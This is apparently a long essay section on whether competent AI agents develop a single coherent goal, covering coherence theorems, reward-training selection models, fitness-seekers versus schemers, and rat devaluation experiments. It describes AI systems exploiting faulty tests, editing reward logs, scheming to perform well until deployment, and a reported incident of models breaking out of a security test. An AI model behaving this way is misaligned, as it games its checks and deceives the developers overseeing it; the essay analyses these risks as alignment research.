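A ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that ranks A above B and B above C still has to decide whether to give up B for a gamble between A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem covers such gambles, which it calls lotteries. It has four axioms, set out here as Elliott Thornley (2023) gives them in *There are no coherence theorems*:

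- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

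An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, which gives every outcome *x* a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = Σ *p*(*x*) *u*(*x*)

If A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, then a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is worth 7. The agent chooses that gamble over B, but it keeps B if the chance of A is only 50%.

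The utility function is a compact summary of choices. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to choose between, and 100 numbers are enough to determine the choice in every pair and between any gambles over those outcomes. But the numbers can be arbitrary, so an agent with a million unrelated likes and dislikes can satisfy the axioms as well as one that only wants money. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an agent's goal can be stated briefly. It also concerns only which options an agent chooses, so a large enough table of choices could satisfy the axioms without any planning.

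### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah's objection is that the conclusion of the theorem is too easy to satisfy. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, he takes any policy at all and defines a utility function over histories, which are complete records of what has happened so far:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy gets 1 at every step, the most it could get, so it maximises this utility. A robot that only twitches on the floor therefore counts as a utility maximiser, and so does the trader who goes in circles, if she values making those trades. Similarly, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them. Shah concludes that we can't infer from intelligence alone that an agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense, though he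 leaves open that people may be likely to build agents that do.

Very capable agents can also have preferences over histories. For example, a trading system could get utility 1 for doing whatever a pure profit-seeker would do, unless that would be illegal, in which case it gets utility 1 for making no trade. Its preferences can be perfectly coherent and it could make a lot of money, but it won't make illegal trades even when they would raise its profits.

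One response, which Ronny Fernandez suggests in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that behaviour is goal-directed when describing it by its consequences is shorter than describing the actions themselves. The twitching robot's utility function contains a complete list of its twitches, so calling the robot a maximiser doesn't shorten the description. For a strong chess program, "it steers towards checkmate" predicts the result of thousands of games in a few words. This test is useful for separating the two cases, but it looks only at behaviour, so a thermostat would pass it too without doing any planning.

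Yudkowsky replied differently in 2026. He argued that Shah had missed how the original argument works, because reinforcement learning in almost any environment where reward depends on later outcomes would eliminate preferences for running in circles. He pointed to an incident that July, described in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and attacked a real company. He said that models with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

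Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that a competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave like a consistent maximiser. Coherence supports only the second. The first needs other support, and training on graded outcomes is a good candidate.

Shah seems right about the theorem, and Yudkowsky seems right that training isn't equally likely to produce every policy the theorem allows. But Yudkowsky's reply relies on a claim about training, and it doesn't settle which mechanism training would produce. A rule such as "never pay to return to something you paid to give up" would stop the money pump just as well as a goal model.

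### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to a different step. He points out that none of the results usually called coherence theorems states that agents must maximise expected utility or else be open to exploitation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to exploitation. The link to exploitation comes from money-pump arguments for the separate axioms, which rest on further assumptions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the case for all four axioms depends on the argument for completeness.

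Thornley illustrates how completeness can fail with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it might still have no preference between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

A money pump can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent holds the egg and a dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent refuses the egg alone because it has already given up the egg plus a dollar, so it keeps the album. He proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences,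 provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Some readers replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since people often use the term for any result linking the absence of some kind of waste to some kind of consistency. That is mostly a dispute about words. It matters more whether an agent with this policy behaves as if its preferences were complete. Within one series of trades it does, because after accepting the album it acts as though the album were better than the egg. But in a separate series it might start with the album and accept the egg alone. No single ranking allows both choices, because the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg, yet the agent still avoids exploitation.

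However, the policy's protection depends on memory. Suppose two copies of the agent share no records. One trades the egg plus a dollar to a merchant for the album, and the other trades the merchant an album for an egg. Together they have lost a dollar, though neither broke the policy. A developer who runs many copies of a system would therefore have some reason to make them share records or to train the gap away.

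### How strong the pressure is

Shah and Thornley show that competence doesn't logically imply a consistent goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the important question is whether competence makes such a goal more likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, but the system may still have internal preferences that conflict with one another.

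Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. The assistant may just like agreeing to offers, but if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, it is failing by its own standards, and somebody has an incentive to fix it. The assistant might correct itself, its developers might retrain it, or it might lose out to a better assistant.

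Grace expects such corrections to leave a system close to where it started, only less conflicted. A system that treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to come to prefer one elaborate sequence of trades. A less conflicted system also wastes less effort, so it pushes the world more forcefully in one direction. She compares an incoherent system to a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its time undoing its own work.

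Competition works this way only if it penalizes waste. One participant in the debate over Shah's essay imagined a pretend stock market run by school pupils who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers. Easy profits would be everywhere. Another replied that those pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the coherent traders to set the prices. Similarly, reinforcement learning removes an inconsistent habit only if the habit reduces reward. Two conflicting habits that never come up in the same training task can both survive.

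Grace acknowledges that we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system that has behavioural tendencies but nothing like preferences. The claim that reflection unifies mixed motives supports a higher estimate of the pressure, while the claim that optimisers are rare among dynamical systems supports a lower one. On Grace's account, the pressure mainly makes existing goals more coherent, and it gives much less reason to expect goals to emerge in a system made only of heuristics.

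### Competent agents and their maps

A stronger mathematical result about what general competence requires concerns world models rather than goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can meet a broad enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can recover an accurate model of its environment. The recovered model describes how the real environment works, whereas older theorems about rational choice can be used to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

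The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses actions based on its goal and the history so far. A goal can be a chain of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such chains. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, so δ = 0 means it does as well as the best possible agent.

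A robot pushing a sticky door illustrates the proof. Suppose a researcher doesn't know the probability that a push opens the door. The researcher gives the robot a choice of two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot's actions show which goal it chose. A competent robot chooses "more than 10" when *r* is 10 and "at most 95" when *r* is 95. The researcher raises *r* one step at a time until the robot switches goals. If it switches at about 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole world model.

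An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate *P̂* is less precise. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never larger than

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect and can handle chains of 51 subgoals. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent, if it can handle chains of 101. Agents that can handle long tasks therefore need a good world model, even if they often fail.

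The team also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer chains.

This doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. To choose the best single push, a robot only needs to know which door is most likely to open, not whether the probability is 30% or 90%, so the probability can't be inferred from its choices. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

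Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The agent "contains" a model only in a weak sense. The previous section's table of moves for every start and target in a maze contains a map in the same sense, because somebody could work out where the walls are by studying the moves, even though looking up a move doesn't involve a map. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which is rarely true outside simple environments.

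Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a goal. Richens and colleagues instead recover a world model from a policy and a goal that the researcher supplies. Their agent would push the door for either target, but the theorem doesn't establish what it would do if nobody gave it a goal. So a general agent must have a world model but may not have a lasting goal of its own.

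### Planning, brevity and constancy

These arguments make planning much more likely in a general agent, especially when combined with the argument from description length. An environment with only 20 states has about 10 trillion possible chains of ten target states. An agent that handles nearly all of them can't plausibly store a separate answer for each, and the theorem implies that its policy encodes the information a planner would need. The agent could still use many heuristics to decide which plans to consider. The case for planning is also weaker for an agent that is competent only at familiar tasks.

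These arguments give almost no support to the idea that the goal would be simple. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows a utility function to assign any numbers to outcomes, and the argument from long tasks works just as well if the goal is complicated.

Whether an agent seeks the same thing in every context depends on what counts as a context. Within one long task, an agent has to keep its goal fairly steady or it will fail. Across tasks, it can take a new goal from each user, or have preferences with gaps that it resolves differently each time. Pressure toward coherence could reduce this variation where it wastes something the agent or its developers value, but an agent wastes nothing by switching goals when a new user asks for something else.

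## How reward training selects between one general aim and many local habits

Reward can shape a network without ever entering it. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward *R* for taking action *a* in state *z* changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · *R* · ∇ log π(*a*|*z*; θ)

The last factor is the direction that makes this action more likely in this state, and η is a small constant that keeps each step short. The reward only sets how far the parameters move and, if it is negative, reverses the direction. The update works even if the network never receives *R* as an input and has no concept of reward.

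### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action it followed. If a network in a maze turned right because of a rule about corners and then reached the cheese, the update strengthens that rule. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes the network without becoming the network's goal. In one of his examples, a cleaning robot might learn a pattern like "if the trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field, run the grabbing routine". The robot would collect trash and earn reward, but the pattern doesn't refer to reward.

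Similarly, people don't always aim for what would reinforce them. Someone may avoid a drug because they know it would feel extraordinarily good and expect that taking it would change what they care about.

Turner and Quintin Pope built shard theory on the same idea. A shard is a set of computations that reward has strengthened in similar circumstances and that become active when such circumstances recur. Their standard example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever computations made the baby reach for the juice in front of it. At first this juice shard is little more than a reflex. As the child's world model improves, the shard can also influence plans, such as walking to the kitchen for juice. By then the child has many other shards, such as those for toys and company, and the situation determines which have the most influence.

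So shard theory predicts a system close to the planner with many competing drives described earlier, not one that only follows rules. Such a system learns to plan, but no single constant goal directs its planning.

The argument in Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" supports a weaker claim than the title, namely that reward *need not* become the goal, since it can strengthen computations that have nothing to do with reward. But if a network reasons about what the grader will reward just before a rewarded action, the same update would strengthen that reasoning. This could happen in a language model, which has read about graders and test suites before its reinforcement learning begins, but not in a maze network, which has no such reasoning to strengthen.

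### Equally fit motivations

Shard theory is vague about which drives should come to dominate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a method for working this out. The model treats a system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training rewards. To judge how well a pattern would fare, one works out what the system would do under its influence and whether those actions would cause training to strengthen the pattern.

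Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Three quite different agents could earn the maximum:

- One wants reward and does whatever produces it.
- One wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and performs well because it expects to have more influence if its developers deploy it.
- One has a mixture of habits. It tries to pass tests, writes in the style the reward model prefers, and exploits a faulty test when it sees one.

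If all three submit the same code, reward alone doesn't favour any of them. An agent that wants to do what its developers intended can score lower than all three, because it won't exploit the faulty tests.

A motive's fitness can also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. As long as passing tests is the only way to raise that number, this motive is as fit as wanting reward itself. Once the agent can edit the log file directly, it may do that and neglect the tests, in which case training will weaken the motive.

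Mallen uses "motivation" to describe behaviour. A motivation can be as small as "close every bracket that was opened", and Mallen doesn't claim that it corresponds to any separate part of the network. So finding that training favours reward-seeking wouldn't show that the network represents reward internally as a goal.

When reward favors several motivations equally, the outcome depends partly on which patterns were already likely before training and partly on how easily the network can represent them, as in the earlier arguments about description length. Mallen also argues more specifically against large mixtures of habits. Each time training introduces an environment for which the agent has no suitable habit, the agent will do better if a general motive leads it to work out what the grader wants. The update will then strengthen that motive, whereas a habit that applies in one environment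 gets strengthened only there.

The strength of this argument depends on how many kinds of reward training uses. A developer might use ten thousand coding problems but score all of them with tests and one reward model. Two motives, one to pass the tests and one to score well with the reward model, would then cover all the problems. Mallen thinks it quite plausible that real training is like this.

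### Meinke's toy model

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, turned the competition into equations in *Physics of RL* (2026). His toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the system reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In all other attempts, it relies on local skill, meaning behaviour that works in this environment and may not transfer to others. The expected reward in one environment is

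*R* = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

where *p* is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *s* is the success rate of such attempts, and *l* is the success rate of the others. Training can raise *R* by improving either skill or by changing how often the system reasons about reward. To keep all three numbers between 0 and 1, the model makes each of them a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), of its own trainable parameter.

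Some illustrative numbers show why reward-seeking starts with a handicap. Suppose *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.6 and *l* = 0.4. Reward-seeking works better, but the system tries it only once in a hundred attempts. Write *p* = σ(*a*) and *l* = σ(*b*). Gradient ascent pushes on each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the expected reward:

- push on the tendency to seek reward: ∂*R*/∂*a* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198
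- push on local skill: ∂*R*/∂*b* = (1 − *p*) *l*(1 − *l*) = 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2376

Training initially pushes local skill 120 times harder. Nearly all attempts exercise the local skill, so nearly all the feedback improves it.

Suppose there are many such environments, the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between them, and local skill doesn't transfer at all. Every environment then strengthens the same tendency, and the effects add up, while each local skill improves only through training in its own environment. Assuming equal learning rates, 120 environments are enough to make the initial pushes toward reward-seeking and local skill equal. If only a tenth of each gain in the tendency carried over to the other environments, it would take nearly 1,200.

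### From first push to final state

Training can push both sides equally at first and still leave them unequal, because the push on *p* depends on the gap *s* − *l*, which shrinks as local skill improves. Once *l* exceeds *s*, training makes reward-seeking rarer.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether skill at reward-seeking also transfers. Suppose the starting numbers are the same, there are 120 environments, and training changes all three quantities. If the tendency transfers fully but the skill doesn't, *p* rises from 1% to only about 1.6% before local skill catches up, and then it falls. Reward-seeking would take over only with roughly 300 environments. If the skill also transfers fully, reward-seeking improves fast enough to stay ahead and takes over almost completely. Local skill then stalls at a little over 0.6 because the system hardly uses it any more. With full transfer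 of both, even 80 environments are enough, although local skill gets the stronger push at first.

The figure of 120 thus compares starting speeds, and the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate after training can be higher or lower. Meinke calls this number the critical diversity. In his simulations, it rises as the initial *p* falls, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. He found the same pattern when environments differed from each other and skills transferred more between similar ones, provided that reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

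In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with an advantage too large for local skill to overcome in time, or if it starts with no advantage but improves much faster. Meinke calls the second case a difference in learnability. A commenter thought this concept probably improves on the behavioral selection model, which did not account for some motivations raising their reward faster than others. For example, a system that reasons about reward may find good strategies sooner. The commenter also found the opposite quite plausible, since a drive specific to one context might make the best strategy there easier to notice.

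### What the model assumes

Meinke calls his assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and lists several of them:

- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and one number per environment captures the tendency.
- Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.
- A skill improves in proportion to how often the system uses it.
- Gains transferred from different environments simply add up.
- Improving a local skill doesn't make reward-seeking attempts any better, or the reverse.
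- Training covers all environments in parallel, where real training often moves from easy ones to hard ones.

He expects some of these to matter little. He tried a version with gradually harder environments and got qualitatively similar results. The assumption that the two skills are separate probably makes reward-seeking look weaker than it is, because a system that has worked out what the grader wants can still use its existing coding skill to write the code.

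One reader also wanted the model to account for how hard each skill is to acquire. If one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, training should favor it for that reason alone, however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking only works by drawing on a local skill in each environment, improving that skill without the extra reasoning would work better.

The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. This limits what we can infer about goals from the model.

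Training on varied tasks favours whatever transfers between them, and much of that is skill, such as careful reading, debugging or checking one's work. A system could learn to do many kinds of task this way without having a general aim.

Another commenter noted that thinking about the grader is also different from planning ahead. A network might interfere slightly with its scoring system by accident, earn more reward, and do it more often, until it did so reliably. This process requires no foresight. The toy model would count the resulting behaviour as a success for reward-seeking only if the network also reasoned about reward, and even then the reasoning might be a short routine.

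Meinke suggests testing the equations on small language models, where researchers can set the initial *p* and the skill gap, because a full-scale training run has too many unknowns. Measurements of reward-seeking in existing models have been mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3.

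### Trait Selection Decomposition

The push on *p* in the toy model is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much attempts vary, and to *s* − *l*, which measures how much better the reward-seeking ones do. With the same gap, the push would be about 25 times as strong at *p* = 0.5 as at *p* = 0.01. If every attempt were alike, or if the reward-seeking ones did no better, there would be no push.

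A trait can also spread by transfer from one training environment to others. Suppose reward-seeking raises the success rate by 0.2 in nine environments and lowers it by 0.1 in a tenth. If the tendency is fully shared across environments, the gains outweigh the loss, and reward-seeking becomes more common in all ten. A general aim can therefore govern behaviour even where a local habit would have earned more reward.

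Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Meinke et al., 2026) extends this kind of analysis beyond toy models. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on real models in several training pipelines. Arguments about which traits training favours have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers common quantities to measure.

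Measurements of this kind could help to test Meinke's hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The hypothesis is plausible even if total computation stays the same, because adding environments leaves fewer attempts for improving each local habit. A million attempts spread over ten environments give each habit 100,000 attempts. Spread over a thousand environments, they give each habit only 1,000, while a strategy that works everywhere can still improve over all million. A test would need to hold total computation fixed, because otherwise adding environments would also add training, and either could have caused the change.

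This is the best reason in the selection literature to expect broad training to produce one general aim. But it applies to training that stops while local habits can still improve. If training continued until every habit was perfect, the general strategy would no longer earn more reward than the habits, and whichever approach had become established first would probably remain.

### Starting points and training order

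The initial value of *p* matters about as much as the number of environments. With the numbers used above, a system that starts at *p* = 0.1 needs 12 environments to equalise the initial pushes, and one that starts at 0.001 needs 1,200. Real training also has a limited number of attempts. If reward-seeking reasoning has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, a thousand attempts will probably contain none of it, and the update can't strengthen reasoning that never occurred. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

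Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, and developers then narrow it to one assistant character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that this character can drift substantially during reinforcement learning, which now uses at least as much computation as the imitation stage, on very different data. A model that starts with a helpful character is more likely to perform well for helpful reasons, but those reasons can still change during training.

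The order of training matters in the toy model for the same reason that gaps do. If developers first train local skill up to 0.6, reward-seeking, also at 0.6, has no advantage, so training does not favor it. If they instead begin with tasks on which local habits fail, and *p* reaches 0.1, reward-seeking starts the later tasks at a much smaller disadvantage. Two systems trained in the same environments but in different orders could therefore end up with different motivations.

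Developers also change the objective during training, mixing several reward functions with training on example answers. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that this can produce ecological generalists, conditional policies or strategy churn, as well as systems that pursue a weighted sum of the objectives. A conditional policy resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise, since the system's behaviour depends on which regime it infers it is in. According to the essay, circuits that are simple and useful under every objective should have the best chance of surviving. This again favours general patterns, but the surviving pattern need not be a goal.

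A system's reason for a rewarded action can matter as much as the action. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. They hope that reward will then strengthen instruction-following instead of reward-seeking. Puria warns that training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to the environments where the prompt appears. The model would then seek reward capably, but only in certain contexts, which fits neither one general aim nor a set of simple habits.

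### Fitness-seekers and schemers

If broad training does produce a single general aim, that aim could be one of several. Meinke's definition of reward-seeking covers systems that pursue reward for its own sake and those that pursue it as a means to something else, so his model can't distinguish between the two.

Mallen distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. A fitness-seeker wants influence over what the deployed system does, or something that closely causes that influence, such as reward. A schemer wants something that this influence would bring about, like the paperclips in the coding example. Mallen considers both simpler than a mixture of habits because each has one goal that applies in every context.

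Mallen's argument for fitness-seekers is that a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning. It has to remember that it seeks reward only to serve a later goal, and keep track of when to stop. If stopping is never the best choice during training, this extra reasoning doesn't help the network, so it might disappear or never develop, leaving a fitness-seeker. The counting argument discussed earlier favors schemers, because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. Mallen's argument seems more informative because it describes something training could act on, but nobody knows how quickly unused reasoning of this kind disappears.

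Fitness-seekers also come in several varieties. One wants reward for the whole episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the return on every action equals the reward for the episode. The two kinds then behave identically in training, and the data can't determine which one has emerged. A third kind wants to remain influential in deployment, even at the cost of reward.

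A system that wants reward for the episode and one that wants lasting influence can behave differently when developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. The first would take the offer, even if it expected its developers to retrain it afterwards, while the second would refuse and look well behaved. Mallen worries that developers who keep removing the first kind could end up selecting for the second, or for schemers.

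A fitness-seeker's goal is also less unified than its short description suggests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a reward-seeker cares only about reward for its own current actions, so two copies of the same network generally don't share a goal. Both follow the rule "get reward for this task", but the rule gives each copy a different target, whereas copies of a classic schemer would all work towards the same outcome.

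Mallen doesn't expect real systems to match any of these types exactly. A system might mostly seek reward but also have a weak long-term aim or some genuine concern for its users, and these could matter more once it believed training was over. Its aims might also change as it thought about them. One commenter on the behavioral selection model expects such reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems, and the model leaves it out.

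## Which observations could tell a goal model from heuristics

As the maze example showed, a perfect table of moves and a perfect planner get the same training score. Watching the network in new situations helps show which one it has learned, but even a complete record of its behaviour wouldn't fully settle the question.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function fit the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

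For any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*, since a planner can ignore *R* and always output π. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may love coffee and plan well, hate coffee and plan terribly, or follow a routine without any preference. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

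The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as short as any:

- a planner that ignores reward and outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
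- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

Any pair that fits can generate π, so it can't be much shorter than π itself, and a few lines of code turn π into any of these three. A realistic account of a person is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways the price people will pay, and why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. (The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the realistic account is the single character "0".)

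The first absurd pair is an extreme version of the heuristics picture, because the reward has no effect on what the system does. The second pair is close to the utility function Shah gave his twitching robot.

The third depends on a reversal of signs, which a small example makes clear. A rat stands at a junction with three arms:

| Arm | *R* | −*R* |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 3 | −3 |
| Water | 1 | −1 |
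| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A system that takes the arm with the highest *R* makes the same choices as one that takes the arm with the lowest −*R*. Both go to the cheese, and if the cheese runs out, both go to the water. No arrangement of the arms can separate them, because reversing every sign in a list turns its largest number into its smallest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that reversing both the goal and the rule for choosing always gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't distinguish what somebody wants from its opposite either.

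An experimenter who could inspect and edit the internals of the two systems could tell them apart. Changing the stored number for cheese to 5 leaves the first system heading for the cheese but sends the second to the water. A third system that follows the rule "cheese arm first, then water arm" has no stored number to change.

People attribute goals to each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they could not have learned from observation alone. With strong enough assumptions, behavioural experiments can identify a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists the assumptions required: the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments.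 But assuming that the agent is a perfect maximiser already settles whether it has a goal or heuristics. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes only that a world model guides the agent, so its conclusions are weaker. It derives limits on how well the agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in new environments.

### Making the food worthless

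Animal psychologists had the same problem for much of the twentieth century. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know that pressing produces it. Or the food may simply have strengthened a reflex, so that the sight of the lever triggers a press. Both rats press equally well during training. The test that separates them, called outcome devaluation, has four steps:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
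2. The experimenter gives the rat the same food for free, then injects lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Control rats get no such pairing of food and illness.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing. The experimenter counts the presses.
4. Pressing produces food again, which checks that the rat really has come to dislike it.

The third step must take place without food. If pressing produced nauseating food, even a reflex would weaken. Without food, the rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

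Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after experimenters devalued the food (recounted in Nelson, 2006, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*). *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a version in which rats earned one food by pressing and got another regardless. The rats pressed less when experimenters devalued the earned food than when they devalued the free one. A general dislike of the place or of eating can't explain this difference.

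Adams then compared short and long practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less once the food had made them ill. Rats that had earned 500 pressed as much as the controls, although the fourth step showed that they disliked the food too. Further experiments, which Nelson also summarises, showed that the amount of practice is only one of the causes:

| Training | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
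|---|---|
| 100 rewards, one per press | Yes |
| 500 rewards, one per press | No |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 rewards for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 100 earned rewards plus several hundred free ones | No |
| About 60 rewards after initial training, where faster pressing brings food sooner | Yes |
| About 60 rewards after initial training, where food depends mainly on elapsed time | No |

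Having a choice during training also helps preserve sensitivity to devaluation. Rats that practised two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive even after long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four. The children touched butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons, and the experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing its clips five times. Children who had always seen both butterflies now preferred the butterfly that played the other cartoon. Children who had seen one butterfly at a time were not sensitive to the change, although they had played about as many clips of each cartoon. This fits the earlier arguments that varied training favours goals, though here two options were enough.

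A related test examines the animal's world model by making lever presses delay a sugar solution that would otherwise arrive by itself. In one experiment, rats that had earned 120 rewards on each lever learned not to press the lever that delayed the solution, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

Persistent pressing shows that the rat isn't using its goal model at that moment, but it may still have one. When Coutureau and Killcross inactivated the infralimbic cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. The knowledge seems to have survived the training, with a habit overriding it. A network could similarly contain a goal model that controls its behavior only in some situations.

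Persistence can also mislead if the devaluation didn't work. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of practice cut back. Later studies could not reproduce this, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* alone describes five failed attempts to produce habits by long practice. Some researchers concluded that habits had already formed on the first day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snacks, perhaps to eat later. They tested 107 students using money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. The amount of practice again made no difference, but far fewer people seemed to act out of habit, and those who did had often misunderstood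 the instructions. People who seemed habitual were often pursuing a goal that the experimenters thought they had removed.

When rats pass the devaluation test, the result shows that the food's current value controls their pressing. But the same rats have separate reasons to drink, explore and avoid danger, so the test can reveal a goal model for one activity without showing that a single goal governs them all.

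### Scoring how goal-directed behaviour looks

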